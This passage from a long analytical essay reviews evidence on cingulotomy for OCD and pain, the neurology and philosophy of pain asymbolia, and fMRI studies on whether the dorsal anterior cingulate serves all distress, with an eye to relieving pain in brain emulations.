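None of the cingulotomy studies had a sham group. Dougherty and colleagues judged sham surgery not feasible. In a 2014 consensus statement, which Aetna summarises, psychiatric and neurosurgical societies said that both cingulotomy and capsulotomy lack the highest level of evidence. Aetna classes cingulotomy as unproven for every psychiatric condition, though it accepts the operation as a last resort for terminal cancer pain.

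The best controlled evidence comes from capsulotomy with the Gamma Knife, which delivers radiation without opening the skull, so a team can simulate treatment without the patient knowing. Lopes and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 16 people with OCD to real or sham treatment, and for a year neither patients nor assessors knew who had received which. Two of the eight treated patients responded and none of the eight sham patients did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median Yale-Brown score fell by 28.6% with real treatment and 5.8% with sham, and this difference was only just statistically significant.

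The small change in the sham group suggests that people with long-standing OCD do not improve much just because they believe they have had brain surgery. The average fall among Dougherty's patients was 28.7%, well above that in the sham group. But eight sham patients are too few to be sure, and patients may hope for more from an operation that opens the skull than from one that does not.

Steele and colleagues offer another argument against a placebo effect. Patients do not know exactly where their lesions are, so if cingulotomy worked only as a placebo, the position of the lesion should not affect the outcome. This is a good argument, but with eight patients a relationship between position and outcome could arise by chance.

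Natural recovery is harder to rule out than a placebo effect. OCD often fluctuates, and people are most likely to agree to brain surgery when it is at its worst. *Long-Term Follow-Up Study of Patients With Refractory Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* notes that there has been very little research on patients whom no treatment has helped. So nobody knows how many of Sheth's patients would have improved over five years without an operation.

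The Boston patients were also unusual. The hospital turned away people who missed appointments or did not take their medication as prescribed, and most of those it accepted kept taking drugs after surgery. Dougherty and colleagues acknowledge that the lesion may have made a previously ineffective drug work. In that case the operation would have relieved distress only indirectly.

### How soon relief comes

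Pain patients often feel better at once, and *Radiofrequency Cingulotomy as a Treatment for Incoercible Pain* lists immediate relief as an advantage of destroying tissue over implanting a stimulator. In OCD, the benefit generally takes three to six months to begin, according to *Surgical treatment of obsessive compulsive disorders*. The share of patients with at least a partial response can then keep growing for years.

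| Group | Earlier follow-up | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Dougherty, one operation | 6 of 26 at 8 months | 13 of 26 at 29 months |
| Dougherty, two or more operations | 4 of 18, 7 months after the second | 7 of 18, 36 months after the second |
| Sheth, all patients | 42% at 11 months | 69% at 64 months, after further surgery in 30 |

The top row is the most informative because those patients had no further surgery between the two dates. But it may exaggerate the trend, since patients who improved by chance would have had less reason to ask for a second operation and so would have stayed in this group.

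Sheth found that of the 24 people with OCD who had at least partly responded at the first follow-up, 20 were still at least partial responders about four years later. In many pain patients, by contrast, relief fades within months. The position of the lesion does not obviously explain the difference, because Dougherty's surgeons aimed two centimetres behind the tip of the frontal horn and recent pain teams aim at almost the same place.

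This fits poorly with the simplest version of the hub hypothesis. If the lesion removed an unpleasantness common to pain and OCD, patients with OCD should be less distressed as soon as the anaesthetic wore off.

That may happen without anyone recording it. Only two of the ten questions on the Yale-Brown scale concern distress. The others cover the time that obsessions and compulsions take up, how far they interfere with life, and how well the patient resists and controls them. If a patient scored 3 out of 4 on every question, and the distress then vanished overnight but nothing else changed, the total would fall from 30 to 24. That is a 20% drop, too small for the patient to count as a responder. The compulsions might then weaken over months, because the patient would have less reason to perform acts that no longer relieved any distress. The Boston team also waited about six months before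 the first assessment. To find out whether the distress lifts first, researchers could ask patients every day for the first fortnight how distressed they were and, separately, how often they washed or checked.

Another possibility is that relief from OCD depends on slow changes elsewhere in the brain. *Postoperative plasticity after cingulotomy in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder* followed four patients and found changes in the right prefrontal cortex and in the white matter that capsulotomy cuts. These changes developed within a year, which is roughly when many patients improve, though a study of four patients is too small to establish that the changes caused the improvement. If they did, the operators of an emulation could not get the same relief just by turning down the ACC. They would have to let the rest of the emulated brain adapt over months of simulated time, or work out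 the later changes and make them directly.

The timing of relief from depression is less certain. Steele's team assessed outcomes after a year and Shields's team after about two and a half years, so neither study shows whether mood lifted in the first week.

Many psychiatric patients have more than one operation. Eighteen of Dougherty's 44 patients had repeat cingulotomies, and 16 of Shields's 33 had more than one procedure. In *Magnetic resonance image-guided stereotactic cingulotomy for intractable psychiatric disease* (1996), 14 of 34 patients with depression, OCD or both had repeat operations. According to PsychiatryOnline, 36% of the people in that series who had not responded at first did respond after further surgery. This could mean the first lesion missed the right spot. But Dougherty and colleagues suspect that some surgeons reoperate too soon, on patients who would have improved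 anyway.

### Experimental pain after psychiatric surgery

People who have a cingulotomy for psychiatric illness usually have no chronic pain. Researchers can therefore apply the same painful stimulus before and after surgery and ask patients to rate its intensity and unpleasantness separately. If the cingulate makes pain unpleasant, the unpleasantness rating should fall after surgery while the intensity rating stays about the same.

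Researchers seem to have tried this with only two patients. Karen Davis and colleagues reported the first case in 1994, a patient with schizoaffective disorder who had also had a capsulotomy. After surgery, painful heat and cold felt more intense and more unpleasant.

The second patient was the man with OCD who rated experimental pain as both more intense and more unpleasant after his cingulotomy (Greenspan, Coghill and colleagues, 2008, *Quantitative somatic sensory testing and functional imaging*). PET scans showed that painful heat activated the midcingulate and the neighbouring supplementary motor area on both sides before surgery, but not afterwards.

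So this patient found pain more unpleasant than before even though the midcingulate had stopped responding to it. In Rainville's hypnosis experiment, activity in the ACC rose and fell with unpleasantness, but Greenspan's case suggests that the part of the ACC that surgeons destroy may not be necessary for pain to feel unpleasant. However, the lesion spared the front of the ACC, and a scan of one person can easily miss a weak response.

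A 22-year-old man had the opposite reaction after a capsulotomy for OCD. Five days after surgery, he rated painful heat as less intense and less unpleasant than before, yet he pulled his hand out of ice-cold water sooner. Six months later, the swelling had gone and his ratings had largely returned to their earlier levels. Even while the effect lasted, it was not the selective loss of unpleasantness that the hub hypothesis predicts.

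These cases are compatible with what pain patients say about their own relief. Cingulotomy might make a year of cancer pain easier to bear without helping with a five-second burn. For example, it might reduce dread about what the pain means, which matters little in a laboratory where the patient knows the heat will soon stop. Weakening an emulation's cingulate could likewise ease long-lasting pain but leave every new injury feeling as bad as before, or worse. Its operators would have to hurt it to find out, though a brief and mild stimulus might be enough.

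## Pain asymbolia and whether pain that does not bother is bad

The two psychiatric patients tested after a cingulotomy found experimental pain more unpleasant than before. People with pain asymbolia, by contrast, notice a pinprick or a burn and often call it painful, but treat it as if it hardly mattered. The condition usually follows a stroke or a tumour in a different part of the brain. It is the best-known example of pain that does not seem to bother the person who has it, so philosophers have used it to ask what makes pain bad.

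Imagine a woman who has had such a stroke. A doctor pushes a needle into her hand, and she smiles and says that the pain is as strong as before. Whether the needle harms her depends on what the stroke has changed and on what can harm a person.

### Anna H.

In August 1927, a 73-year-old woman known as Anna H. arrived at the psychiatric and neurological clinic of Vienna University after an apparent stroke. Paul Schilder and his student Erwin Stengel published her case the next year, and Jahn and Steinberg (2020) retell it in *Die Schmerzasymbolie*. She had still been working as a saleswoman, but now she had difficulty speaking and carrying out skilled movements. Her response to pain was so odd that her doctors kept testing it. They pricked, struck and pinched her limbs, belly, face and tongue, poured cold water over her limbs, and held a flame to her finger. They also blew a whistle beside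 her ear and burned magnesium wire in front of her eyes.

She noticed all of this. Sometimes she twitched or rubbed the spot, but she never pulled away properly or tried to escape. Once she lifted her skirt and offered the doctors a place on her thigh that they had already pricked. When they asked if she was in pain, she said yes, and once she thanked them, saying it "was quite good" and had hurt her so much. She stayed friendly when they threatened her with a knife and a hammer. She also injured herself with a needle and tweezers, apparently out of curiosity.

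Anna H. died three months later. The autopsy showed damage in her left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, and an older injury in the left frontal lobe that Schilder thought irrelevant. By 1930 he and Stengel had collected 11 cases. Because the patients ignored threats as well as pain, Schilder considered the name "danger asymbolia" but kept "pain asymbolia". Klein and Duval (2023) explain in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* that German neurologists of the time used "asymbolia" to mean a failure to connect a word or sensation with its meaning.

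### Six patients in 1988

The most careful later study, *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), describes six patients, four with damage in the left hemisphere and two with damage in the right. The damage varied in extent but always included the insula. Damage to one side of the brain had made these patients indifferent to pain over the whole body.

Berthier's team accepted only patients who were alert and cooperative, had no dementia, confusion or psychiatric history, and could still perceive pain. The tests included painful heat or cold, heavy pressure, overstretched joints, squeezed tendons and pinpricks (Griffith and Kind, 2023, *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*). None of the six patients withdrew or grimaced, and some smiled or laughed (Bain, 2014, *Pains that Don’t Hurt*). Their heart rate and sweating increased as they would in anyone else, whereas Anna H.'s doctors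 had seen no reaction in her pulse or pupils.

Five of the six also ignored spoken warnings that something painful was coming. They did not seem worried about their condition and did not learn to protect themselves, which sometimes led to serious injury outside the laboratory. Bain thinks people with asymbolia are even worse at learning what to avoid than people born unable to feel pain. He also cites a man described by Hemphill and Stengel in 1940 who recognised the horn of an approaching lorry but did not react, and was nearly run over.

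Three of Berthier's patients also took a test in which an electric current was increased until they called it painful, and then until they called it intolerable. On average they first reported pain at 5.1 milliamperes, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. The gap between the painful and intolerable currents was more than 600% larger in the patients than in the healthy people. With so few people, the small difference in threshold could be chance, but the large difference in endurance is less likely to be.

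This test shows that the patients could tell when a stimulus became painful, but it does not show how strong a severe pain felt to them. The smiling woman is therefore a clearer example of pain that does not bother someone than the real cases are. Anna H. said she was hurt a great deal, but a patient of Pötzl and Stengel's in 1937 said only that a stimulus hurt "a bit" and did not bother him. For some patients, the pain may have become weaker as well as less unpleasant.

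### How asymbolia differs from cingulotomy

The insula lies on the outer side of each hemisphere, well away from the target of a cingulotomy. Asymbolia and the effects of cingulotomy may still have something in common, since Jahn and Steinberg suggest that damage to the connections between the insula and the cingulate contributes to asymbolia. But the patients behave very differently. Most cingulotomy patients are still bothered by their pain, though less than before, and some are as bothered as ever. Berthier's asymbolia patients did not pull away from any of the painful stimuli. Surgeons' lists of complications after cingulotomy do not include putting fingers in flames or ignoring oncoming traffic.

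The pain also differs, since cingulotomy patients usually describe pain that an illness or injury has caused for months or years, whereas doctors test for asymbolia with brief new pains. Bain points out that lobotomy patients who no longer minded their chronic pain still winced and withdrew when something new hurt them, which suggests they had only become less anxious about the old pain. That would not explain the smiling woman, who does not react to new pain at all.

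### Whether people with asymbolia feel pain

Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients were in pain. Many of them had aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, so their answers are hard to interpret. One of Schilder and Stengel's patients, answering a leading question, said that a pinprick hurt but that she did not know what it really was, and wondered if it was her heart. Two patients in a 1948 study repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. In Schilder and Stengel's 1931 summary of ten cases, five patients recovered from asymbolia as they recovered from aphasia. Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia may be a symptom of several different disorders rather than a condition of its own.

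Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, find these reasons relatively weak. Patients who never call anything painful may have been misdiagnosed, and Bain counts people as asymbolic only if they say they feel pain. But excluding such patients leaves few cases, many of them old, and Bain makes his conclusions conditional on the existence of people like the smiling woman.

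Griffith and Kind also object that if unpleasantness is an essential part of pain, nobody can consistently say that people with asymbolia feel pain without it. They accept that this objection does not apply to philosophers who think pain has no essential features. It also makes little difference to the woman's welfare, because if her sensation is strong but not at all unpleasant, calling it something other than pain will not make it better or worse for her.

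### Pain without its unpleasantness

The philosopher Nikola Grahek brought asymbolia to the attention of other philosophers in his book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*. Patients with asymbolia can identify a painful stimulus and say they are in pain, yet they are not distressed and do nothing to protect themselves. Grahek infers that ordinary pain has at least two parts, a sensation and an unpleasantness that moves people to act, and that these patients have only the sensation. Klein and Duval explain that, on this view, damage to the back of the insula prevents signals from the limbic system, which would make the pain unpleasant, from joining the sensory signals.

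On this account, the smiling woman is telling the truth. She should rate the needle high for intensity and zero for unpleasantness. She should still jump aside if someone swung a hammer at her, because a hammer that has not yet landed causes no pain. But most of the patients did not try to avoid threats like this.

Grahek suggested that the damage might also cut off sights and sounds from the emotions they would normally arouse. This could explain why patients ignored the hammer and the lorry. But, as Bain objects, it does not explain why they also ignored verbal warnings. A person who believes that someone is about to burn her has a reason to move, whatever she sees or hears. Grahek also suggested that patients who cannot have unpleasant pain stop associating threats with pain. But people born unable to feel pain still try to avoid injury, so fear of pain cannot be the only motive.

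### Pain without care for the body

In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein begins with the observation that people with asymbolia ignore threats, including needles, hammers and warnings. They would ignore all of these if they no longer cared whether their bodies stayed intact. Klein therefore concludes that the fault lies in how patients relate to their pain, not in the pain itself.

Klein also proposes that a pain is a command, such as an order to keep weight off a twisted ankle. Griffith and Kind compare the asymbolic to someone who hears a police officer shout "stop" but does not realise that the order is for him. The command is intact, but it has no authority over a person who does not care about the body it protects. Klein's account predicts that indifference to pain will come with indifference to other bodily dangers, as most of the case reports describe. It also predicts that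 asymbolia will resemble depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves and their experiences.

The woman's smile is hard to explain. Bain, who worked from a manuscript of Klein's paper, takes Klein to mean that asymbolic pain is as unpleasant as ordinary pain. If so, she should at least say that the pain is horrible and want it to stop, even if she is indifferent to her hand. In the published version, as Griffith and Kind describe it, Klein separates pain from suffering. Suffering is a further reaction to the command, such as finding it disagreeable, and a person can have the pain without it. That makes the smile easier to understand, but Klein still needs to explain why someone who has stopped caring about her body should also stop minding the command.

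Bain tries to supply the missing step. In his view, an unpleasant pain is an experience that represents part of the body as damaged and that damage as bad. He argues that damage can strike someone as bad in this way only if she cares about what is damaged. Someone who watches a rock fall towards a vase, for example, will be afraid for the vase only if she cares about it. Bain thinks people with asymbolia do not care about their bodies, so they feel the damage but it does not strike them as bad, and their pain is not unpleasant.

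Bain's account explains both the smile and the indifference to hammers. It also makes the risky prediction that anyone who has really stopped caring about their body will find pain neutral. Suicidal people and people who hate their bodies seem to be counterexamples, since pain still hurts them. Bain replies that they have not lost this basic care. A suicidal person overrides it, and someone can be disgusted by a body she still cares about. Anna H. is a harder case because she still drank when she was thirsty. If thirst is unpleasant because it represents the body's condition as bad, she should not have minded it. Bain answers that there may be two kinds of bodily care, one concerned with damage and one with needs, and that asymbolia removes only the first. This is possible, but he offers no independent evidence for it.

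Martinez, in *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, sketches a theory that keeps Grahek's two parts of pain and treats the part missing in asymbolia as a command. Bain had already objected to combining these ideas, arguing that it is unclear why losing care for the body would remove a command.

### Pain that does not feel like one's own

Philip Gerrans, also a philosopher, proposes in *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* (2020) that the patients do not experience the pain as theirs. On his account, the pain seems to happen to "my body" without being "mine". He developed this idea because he thinks the usual site of damage does not fit a simple loss of distress. Researchers associate distress with the front of the insula, but he takes the damage to be usually at the back.

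Gerrans (2024) argues in *Pain suffering and the self* that the back of the insula combines signals about the state of the body into a sense of being a physical self. The front then helps to evaluate what those signals mean for the person. If damage at the back prevents a pain signal from registering as part of the self, the brain does not evaluate it, so no distress follows. On this account, the smiling woman would feel a strong pain but sense that it did not concern her. An insult or bad news could still upset her, because that distress does not depend on pain signals.

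Some people with depersonalisation describe their pain as if it belonged to someone else. The asymbolia cases give Gerrans's account less support. Anna H. said that the stimulus had hurt her and showed the doctors where they had pricked her, which one would not expect if the pain felt like a stranger's. Her autopsy pointed to the parietal lobe, not the insula. A version of the objection to Grahek also applies to Gerrans, because a spoken warning reaches the brain through hearing and language and does not need the back of the insula to register it as a bodily signal.

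Bain's account fits the behaviour best, since it explains how patients respond to both pain and threats without implying that they are wrong about how they feel. Its weakness is that nobody has measured care for the body separately from reactions to danger. Researchers could ask patients whether they would pay to avoid an injury they had been promised would be painless. Grahek's account predicts that they would be as willing to pay as anyone else, while Bain's and Klein's predict that they would be much less willing.

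### If only unpleasantness is bad

The philosopher Sascha Fink disputes the intuitive view that pain is always unpleasant and therefore always bad to some degree. One of his examples, according to the blog Conscious Entities, is the burn of hot chillies, which regular eaters do not find unpleasant. A critic can reply that the burn is too mild to be unpleasant, but that reply does not work for asymbolia if people like the smiling woman feel severe pain and do not mind it.

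If pain is bad only because of how unpleasant it feels, the needle does not in itself harm the woman on Grahek's, Bain's or Gerrans's view. It does not harm her on Klein's published view either, provided that she has the pain without the suffering. Only the view that Bain found in Klein's manuscript implies that she suffers as much as before, even though she smiles.

The case reports give little support to that possibility. Berthier's patients did not describe the stimuli as unpleasant, and they had no obvious reason to lie. Their faster pulse and sweating are weak evidence of hidden suffering, because nociception can raise the heart rate without felt pain. A more likely possibility, which Griffith and Kind attribute to Thomas Park, is that asymbolic pain is still unpleasant, but far less so than normal pain. If so, the needle would harm the woman slightly.

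### If frustrated desires are bad

On another view, things are bad for people when those things frustrate their desires. Bain explains that George Pitcher defined unpleasant pain as a sensation of bodily damage together with a desire, for its own sake, that the sensation stop. If the woman has no such desire, the pain does not harm her. A doctor could check by offering her a safe, free painkiller. If she said that the pain did not bother her but took the drug anyway, she might still want the pain to stop. Anna H., who offered her thigh for more pricks, presumably would not have taken it.

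This view and the previous one usually lead to the same conclusion, because people want unpleasant pain to stop. They lead to different conclusions about a person whose pain feels terrible but who does not want it to stop. Bain (2013), in *What makes pains unpleasant?*, argues that an inclination to stop a pain cannot explain why its unpleasantness gives someone a reason to act. If he is right, the terrible feeling is bad for this person even though it frustrates no desire.

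Asymbolia raises another problem for the desire view. If the stroke has removed the woman's wish to keep her hand, and she has no plans that require it, then burning it badly would frustrate nothing she wants. Most people would still say the burn was bad for her. A defender of the view could count the desires she had before the stroke. But those included a desire not to be in pain, so the needle might then count as harming her too. The best reply is probably that she wanted to avoid pain because it was unpleasant, and that this desire does not extend to pain that is not unpleasant.

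### If losing the capacity to care is a harm

So far the woman may be better off than an ordinary patient with a needle in her hand, as long as someone protects her from injury. But she may have lost something of value even if the pain itself is harmless. Someone who stopped caring about her child would worry much less, yet few people would choose this, even if they knew others would keep the child safe.

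The comparison is inexact because a child matters for its own sake, whereas a person may have reason to care about her skin mainly because damage to it leads to pain, disability and death. If so, most of the harm in losing concern for one's body comes from burns and accidents, which good nursing could prevent. The loss is also narrower than general apathy, since people with asymbolia can still have other negative emotions. But some of them seek out injury as well as tolerating it, which suggests that their judgement about their own bodies is impaired even when nothing bad results.

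People with asymbolia may not notice what they have lost, just as some cingulotomy patients do not miss their lost initiative, so we cannot judge how serious the loss is from their cheerfulness. The woman's smile is better evidence of how the needle feels to her than of whether the stroke has harmed her.

How much she has lost depends on which account of asymbolia is correct. If Grahek is right, she has lost little besides the unpleasantness of pain, and her indifference to hammers has some other cause. If Klein or Bain is right, she has stopped caring about her body, and is indifferent to pain as a result. Gerrans would say that some of her bodily experience no longer feels like hers, which might be a different kind of harm.

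If a patient did not mind pain but still ducked when someone swung at her, that would suggest that a person or an emulation can stop finding pain unpleasant and still care about being harmed. Bain mentions that one of Berthier's six patients responded to visual threats, but Griffith and Kind describe all six as lacking an adequate appreciation of such threats, so even this one case is uncertain.

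## Whether one brain region serves all distress

A hub intervention would relieve an emulation's grief and panic along with its pain only if one region helps make all of them unpleasant. Asymbolia gives little support for such a region, because people with the condition can still have other negative emotions. Most of the evidence for one comes from brain scans, and the usual candidate is the dorsal ACC, or midcingulate, where surgeons make cingulotomy lesions.

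### Social rejection and physical pain

Eisenberger points out in *The Neural Bases of Social Pain* that people in many cultures describe rejection in words for bodily pain, such as "hurt feelings". *Does Rejection Hurt?* (Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams, 2003) proposed that this is more than a metaphor. Young mammals depend on their carers, so evolution may have built the system that keeps them close on top of the older system for pain. Animal experiments gave this idea some support. Squirrel monkeys stop making spontaneous separation calls after losing the cingulate, and in hamster mothers the same damage disrupts the behaviour that keeps their pups near.

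The team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity, to scan people during a computer game of catch. The 13 participants were all college students, according to Scientific American. They believed the other two players were people in other scanners, but a computer program controlled both. In the first scan the students only watched, because the experimenters had told them the link was not yet working. In the second they played. In the third they received seven throws, then the other players threw only to each other for about 45 throws. Afterwards the students rated how distressed they had felt.

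The dorsal ACC was more active when the players excluded the students than when they included them. The increase was larger in students who reported more distress, with a correlation of 0.88 at one point in the region. In part of the right prefrontal cortex, the increase was larger in students who reported less distress, and the team suggested that this area reduces activity in the ACC.

A correlation from 13 people is imprecise. The team also reported the correlation only at points they had selected because activity there tracked distress, which inflates correlations, as Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2009. Exclusion may also simply have drawn the students' attention. Eisenberger and colleagues reply that playing takes more attention than watching, yet the dorsal ACC was more active when the students watched. But while watching, the students thought a technical fault was keeping them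 out, and nobody asked how they felt about it. They may have been hurt anyway, or the region may become active without distress.

Later studies of rejection disagree about whether the dorsal ACC responds to it. *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity* cites a meta-analysis in which rejection activated the insula and lower parts of the ACC, but not the dorsal part. *Adolescent empathy predicts reduced neural responses to social rejection in adulthood* cites meta-analytic evidence that the dorsal part and two other parts of the ACC do respond, and links the dorsal part to cognitive conflict. Being dropped from a game is surprising as well as hurtful, so either the surprise or the hurt could explain a response. According to *The salience of self, not social pain*, the dorsal ACC and insula respond to how much an event concerns oneself.

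Ethan Kross and colleagues studied a more painful kind of rejection in *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (2011). They scanned 40 people who felt intensely rejected after an unwanted break-up, as NEJM Clinician describes. In some trials, participants looked at a photograph of their former partner and thought about the rejection, or looked at a photograph of a friend and thought about something pleasant. In others, they felt warmth or painful heat on the forearm. They rated the painful heat and the rejection as similarly distressing.

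This time rejection also activated S2 and the back of the insula, which process the sensory side of pain. When the team checked these locations against more than 500 published studies, activity there indicated physical pain with a predictive value of up to 88%. The team concluded that rejection and physical pain share a sensory representation. But people seldom mistake rejection for a burn on the arm, so these regions may do something that both experiences require without producing the feeling of bodily pain.

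### Pain, fear and difficult tasks

Rejection and heat are only two kinds of distress. *The Integration of Negative Affect, Pain, and Cognitive Control* (Shackman, Salomons and colleagues, 2011) combined 192 experiments with about 3,000 participants. Some experiments caused pain, some induced emotions such as fear, anger or disgust, and some tested mental control with tasks such as the Stroop test. The paper mapped where the reported peaks in brain activity clustered for each type of experiment, and found that all three types activated the same region in the front half of the midcingulate.

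Other findings suggest that pain and negative emotion have something in common. Shackman and colleagues cite evidence that a placebo painkiller makes unpleasant pictures less upsetting, and that anti-anxiety drugs that are not painkillers can still reduce pain. People prone to negative emotion tend to find experimental pain more unpleasant.

But the region also responds to tasks that cause little if any suffering, such as naming the colours of words. Shackman and colleagues' adaptive control hypothesis proposes that it helps people choose an action when the best choice is uncertain and a mistake could have bad consequences. Pain and fear often create such situations, as do confusing tasks. When they call the region a hub, they mean that it connects information about punishment with the brain's motor centres, not that it makes experiences unpleasant.

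In one of their examples, monkeys with damage to the corresponding area are less reluctant than other monkeys to take food placed above a moving toy snake. These monkeys may feel less afraid, or their fear may affect their behavior less. If the same uncertainty applies to an emulation, weakening its midcingulate might leave it just as distressed but worse at responding to the cause. Weakening the region might also dull the pursuit of pleasure, since rewards activate it too.

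The overlap between the three types of experiment has a volume of 11.7 cubic centimetres, but a cingulotomy destroys only about 1 cubic centimetre. The centre of the overlap also lies 6 or 7 millimetres further back and 12 millimetres higher than the lesions in the depression and OCD studies. These distances are approximate because the teams used different brain maps. Averaging many people's scans also makes the overlap look larger, but a cingulotomy still probably removes only part of it. If the whole region were a common affective hub, the operation could give incomplete relief because so much of the hub survived.

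Vogt (2005) found that activity caused by pain and by negative emotion does "not simply overlap" when each part of the cingulate is examined separately. Combining studies of different people can hide such differences, so in *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex*, Yao, Liu and colleagues gave the same 23 people painful heat, the threat of an electric shock and a demanding mental task. They describe the evidence for adaptive control as still limited.

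### How pattern analysis works

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. Two experiences can raise a region's average activity by the same amount even if they activate different voxels within it. The invented numbers below illustrate this for a region of four voxels.

| Experience | Voxel A | Voxel B | Voxel C | Voxel D | Average |
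|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Painful heat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Photo of a friend | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Photo of a former partner | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The averages don't distinguish pain from rejection, but two sums do. The sum of A and C rises from 2 to 6 when warmth becomes painful heat, and stays at 2 for both photographs. The sum of B and D rises only for the photograph of the former partner.

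A real analysis uses hundreds or thousands of voxels and gives each one a weight. The computer multiplies each voxel's activity by its weight and adds up the results to get a score. It chooses the weights that best separate heat from warmth in all but one of the participants, tests them on the person left out, and repeats this until it has tested everyone.

The researchers can then apply the pain weights to the brain activity evoked by the photographs. If the weights also distinguish the former partner from the friend, the two kinds of distress have a similar pattern of activity. If they do no better than chance, the pattern they measure in pain is either absent in rejection or too weak to detect.

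### Different patterns for different kinds of distress

In *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (2014), Woo, Koban and colleagues applied this method to 60 people who had been through a break-up. Forty of them had taken part in the 2011 study, and Kross co-wrote both papers.

The pain pattern distinguished heat from warmth with 92% accuracy, but it distinguished photographs of former partners from those of friends with only 59% accuracy, which was not significantly better than chance. The rejection pattern was 80% accurate for the photographs and 59% accurate for heat and warmth. The team also trained patterns on the dorsal ACC alone. In that region, the pain pattern was 85% accurate for pain and the rejection pattern was 71% accurate for rejection, but each was at chance for the other experience.

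A single signal for how unpleasant an experience is would not easily produce this result. The participants had rated the heat and the rejection as almost equally unpleasant, at 4.1 and 4.3 on a five-point scale, so such a signal should have responded to both. In resting scans of another 91 people, activity in the dorsal ACC's pain pattern rose and fell with activity in the thalamus and the back of the insula, while its rejection pattern followed activity in regions that help people think about others. Woo and colleagues therefore abandoned the view, which some of them had defended in 2011, that the overlap showed a shared representation.

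However, being burned differs from remembering a break-up in many ways besides the kind of unpleasantness, so some of the difference between the patterns may reflect memory or thoughts about another person. A shared pattern could also exist without being found, because fMRI blurs the activity of neighbouring neurons and could miss a small group that responded to both experiences.

Similar studies have separated other kinds of distress. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, found a pattern that predicted how upset people were by unpleasant pictures but did not respond to physical pain. The pattern extended across several brain systems, none of which was necessary or sufficient for the prediction. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate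 brain patterns*, found different patterns for feeling pain and for watching someone else in pain. Even the pain of exclusion and the pain of separation may differ, since in *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain‐Wide Representations Across Social Contexts* no single network predicted people's empathy for both.

The brain patterns for different kinds of distress are not always completely separate. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* compared 165 people's brain activity during bodily pain with patterns from earlier studies. The activity matched the pain pattern best, the rejection pattern about a quarter as well, and the pattern for unpleasant pictures about a twelfth as well. The last two matches are weak but statistically significant, so there may be a small common element.

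*Generalizable representations of pain, cognitive control, and negative emotion in medial frontal cortex* (Philip Kragel and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies with 270 participants to look for patterns of brain activity that hold across laboratories. The studies covered several kinds of each experience, so pain included heat, pressure and discomfort in the internal organs. The pattern common to the different pains was in the front of the midcingulate, while the one common to negative emotions was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, lower and further forward. If these patterns show where the brain makes each kind of experience unpleasant, a cingulotomy should relieve pain better than it relieves sadness or fear.

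Marta Čeko and colleagues (2022) found more in common between different kinds of unpleasant experience. For *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, they exposed people to painful heat, painful pressure, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures, each at four intensities. One pattern of brain activity predicted how bad people felt with all four types of stimulus, and other patterns were specific to one type. The specific patterns lay largely in the early sensory pathways. The common pattern was spread across the midline of the brain, the insula, the somatosensory cortex and other regions.

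This is better evidence for a shared unpleasantness than a simple overlap in activity would be, but it does not identify a single place where one could switch that unpleasantness off. The four types of stimulus also did not include grief or panic. A remembered loss may resemble a burn less than a loud noise does, which could be why the 2014 study found no shared pattern in the dorsal ACC.

The most recent large study suggests that the insula is similarly mixed. In *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes*, Kwon, Bo and colleagues (2026) report that some of the insula's representations are shared among pain, other unpleasant experiences, pleasant experiences and cognitive control, while others are selective for one of these.

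Whether pain and grief share one circuit or use two intermingled ones matters more to an emulation's operators than to a surgeon. If the circuits are separate, a surgeon's lesion would still destroy both, whereas the operators could in principle weaken the pain neurons alone. Doing so would not relieve the emulation's grief.

### The dispute over whether the dorsal ACC is selective for pain

While these pattern studies were appearing, Lieberman and Eisenberger argued that the dorsal ACC does specialise in pain. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain* (2015), they used Neurosynth, an automated database of more than 10,000 fMRI studies, to compare four explanations of activity in the region. Pain explained it better than executive control, conflict or salience. They suggested that the region may monitor threats to survival more broadly, including pain and possibly rejection.

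Reverse inference means inferring a mental state from brain activity, and its conclusions depend on how common the state is. If the dorsal ACC were active in 60% of pain studies and 20% of other studies, and half of all studies were about pain, then 75% of the studies showing activity there would be about pain. If only 5% of all studies were about pain, that share would fall to about 14%, even with the same activation rates.

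Tal Yarkoni, who developed Neurosynth, objected on his blog that Lieberman and Eisenberger had compared only a few terms, and that their statistic measures how confident one can be that an association exists, not how strong or exclusive it is. With a large enough database, a region can be reliably associated with pain and still respond to many other things. Yarkoni, Tor Wager, Shackman and others repeated the case against selectivity in a letter, *Pain in the ACC?* (2016). Lieberman, Eisenberger and two colleagues replied that a fair comparison should give each explanation the same starting probability, because the number of published studies reflects what scientists choose to investigate.

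Equal starting probabilities are reasonable for comparing four explanations, but they don't rule out a better fifth one. The critics have the stronger case on whether the region responds selectively to pain. In the recordings from cingulotomy patients, for example, nearly a third of the neurons fired more after a reduced reward, with no pain involved. But a region that responds to pain, effort, surprise and disappointment is not necessarily a hub for distress.

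### Brain activity without pain

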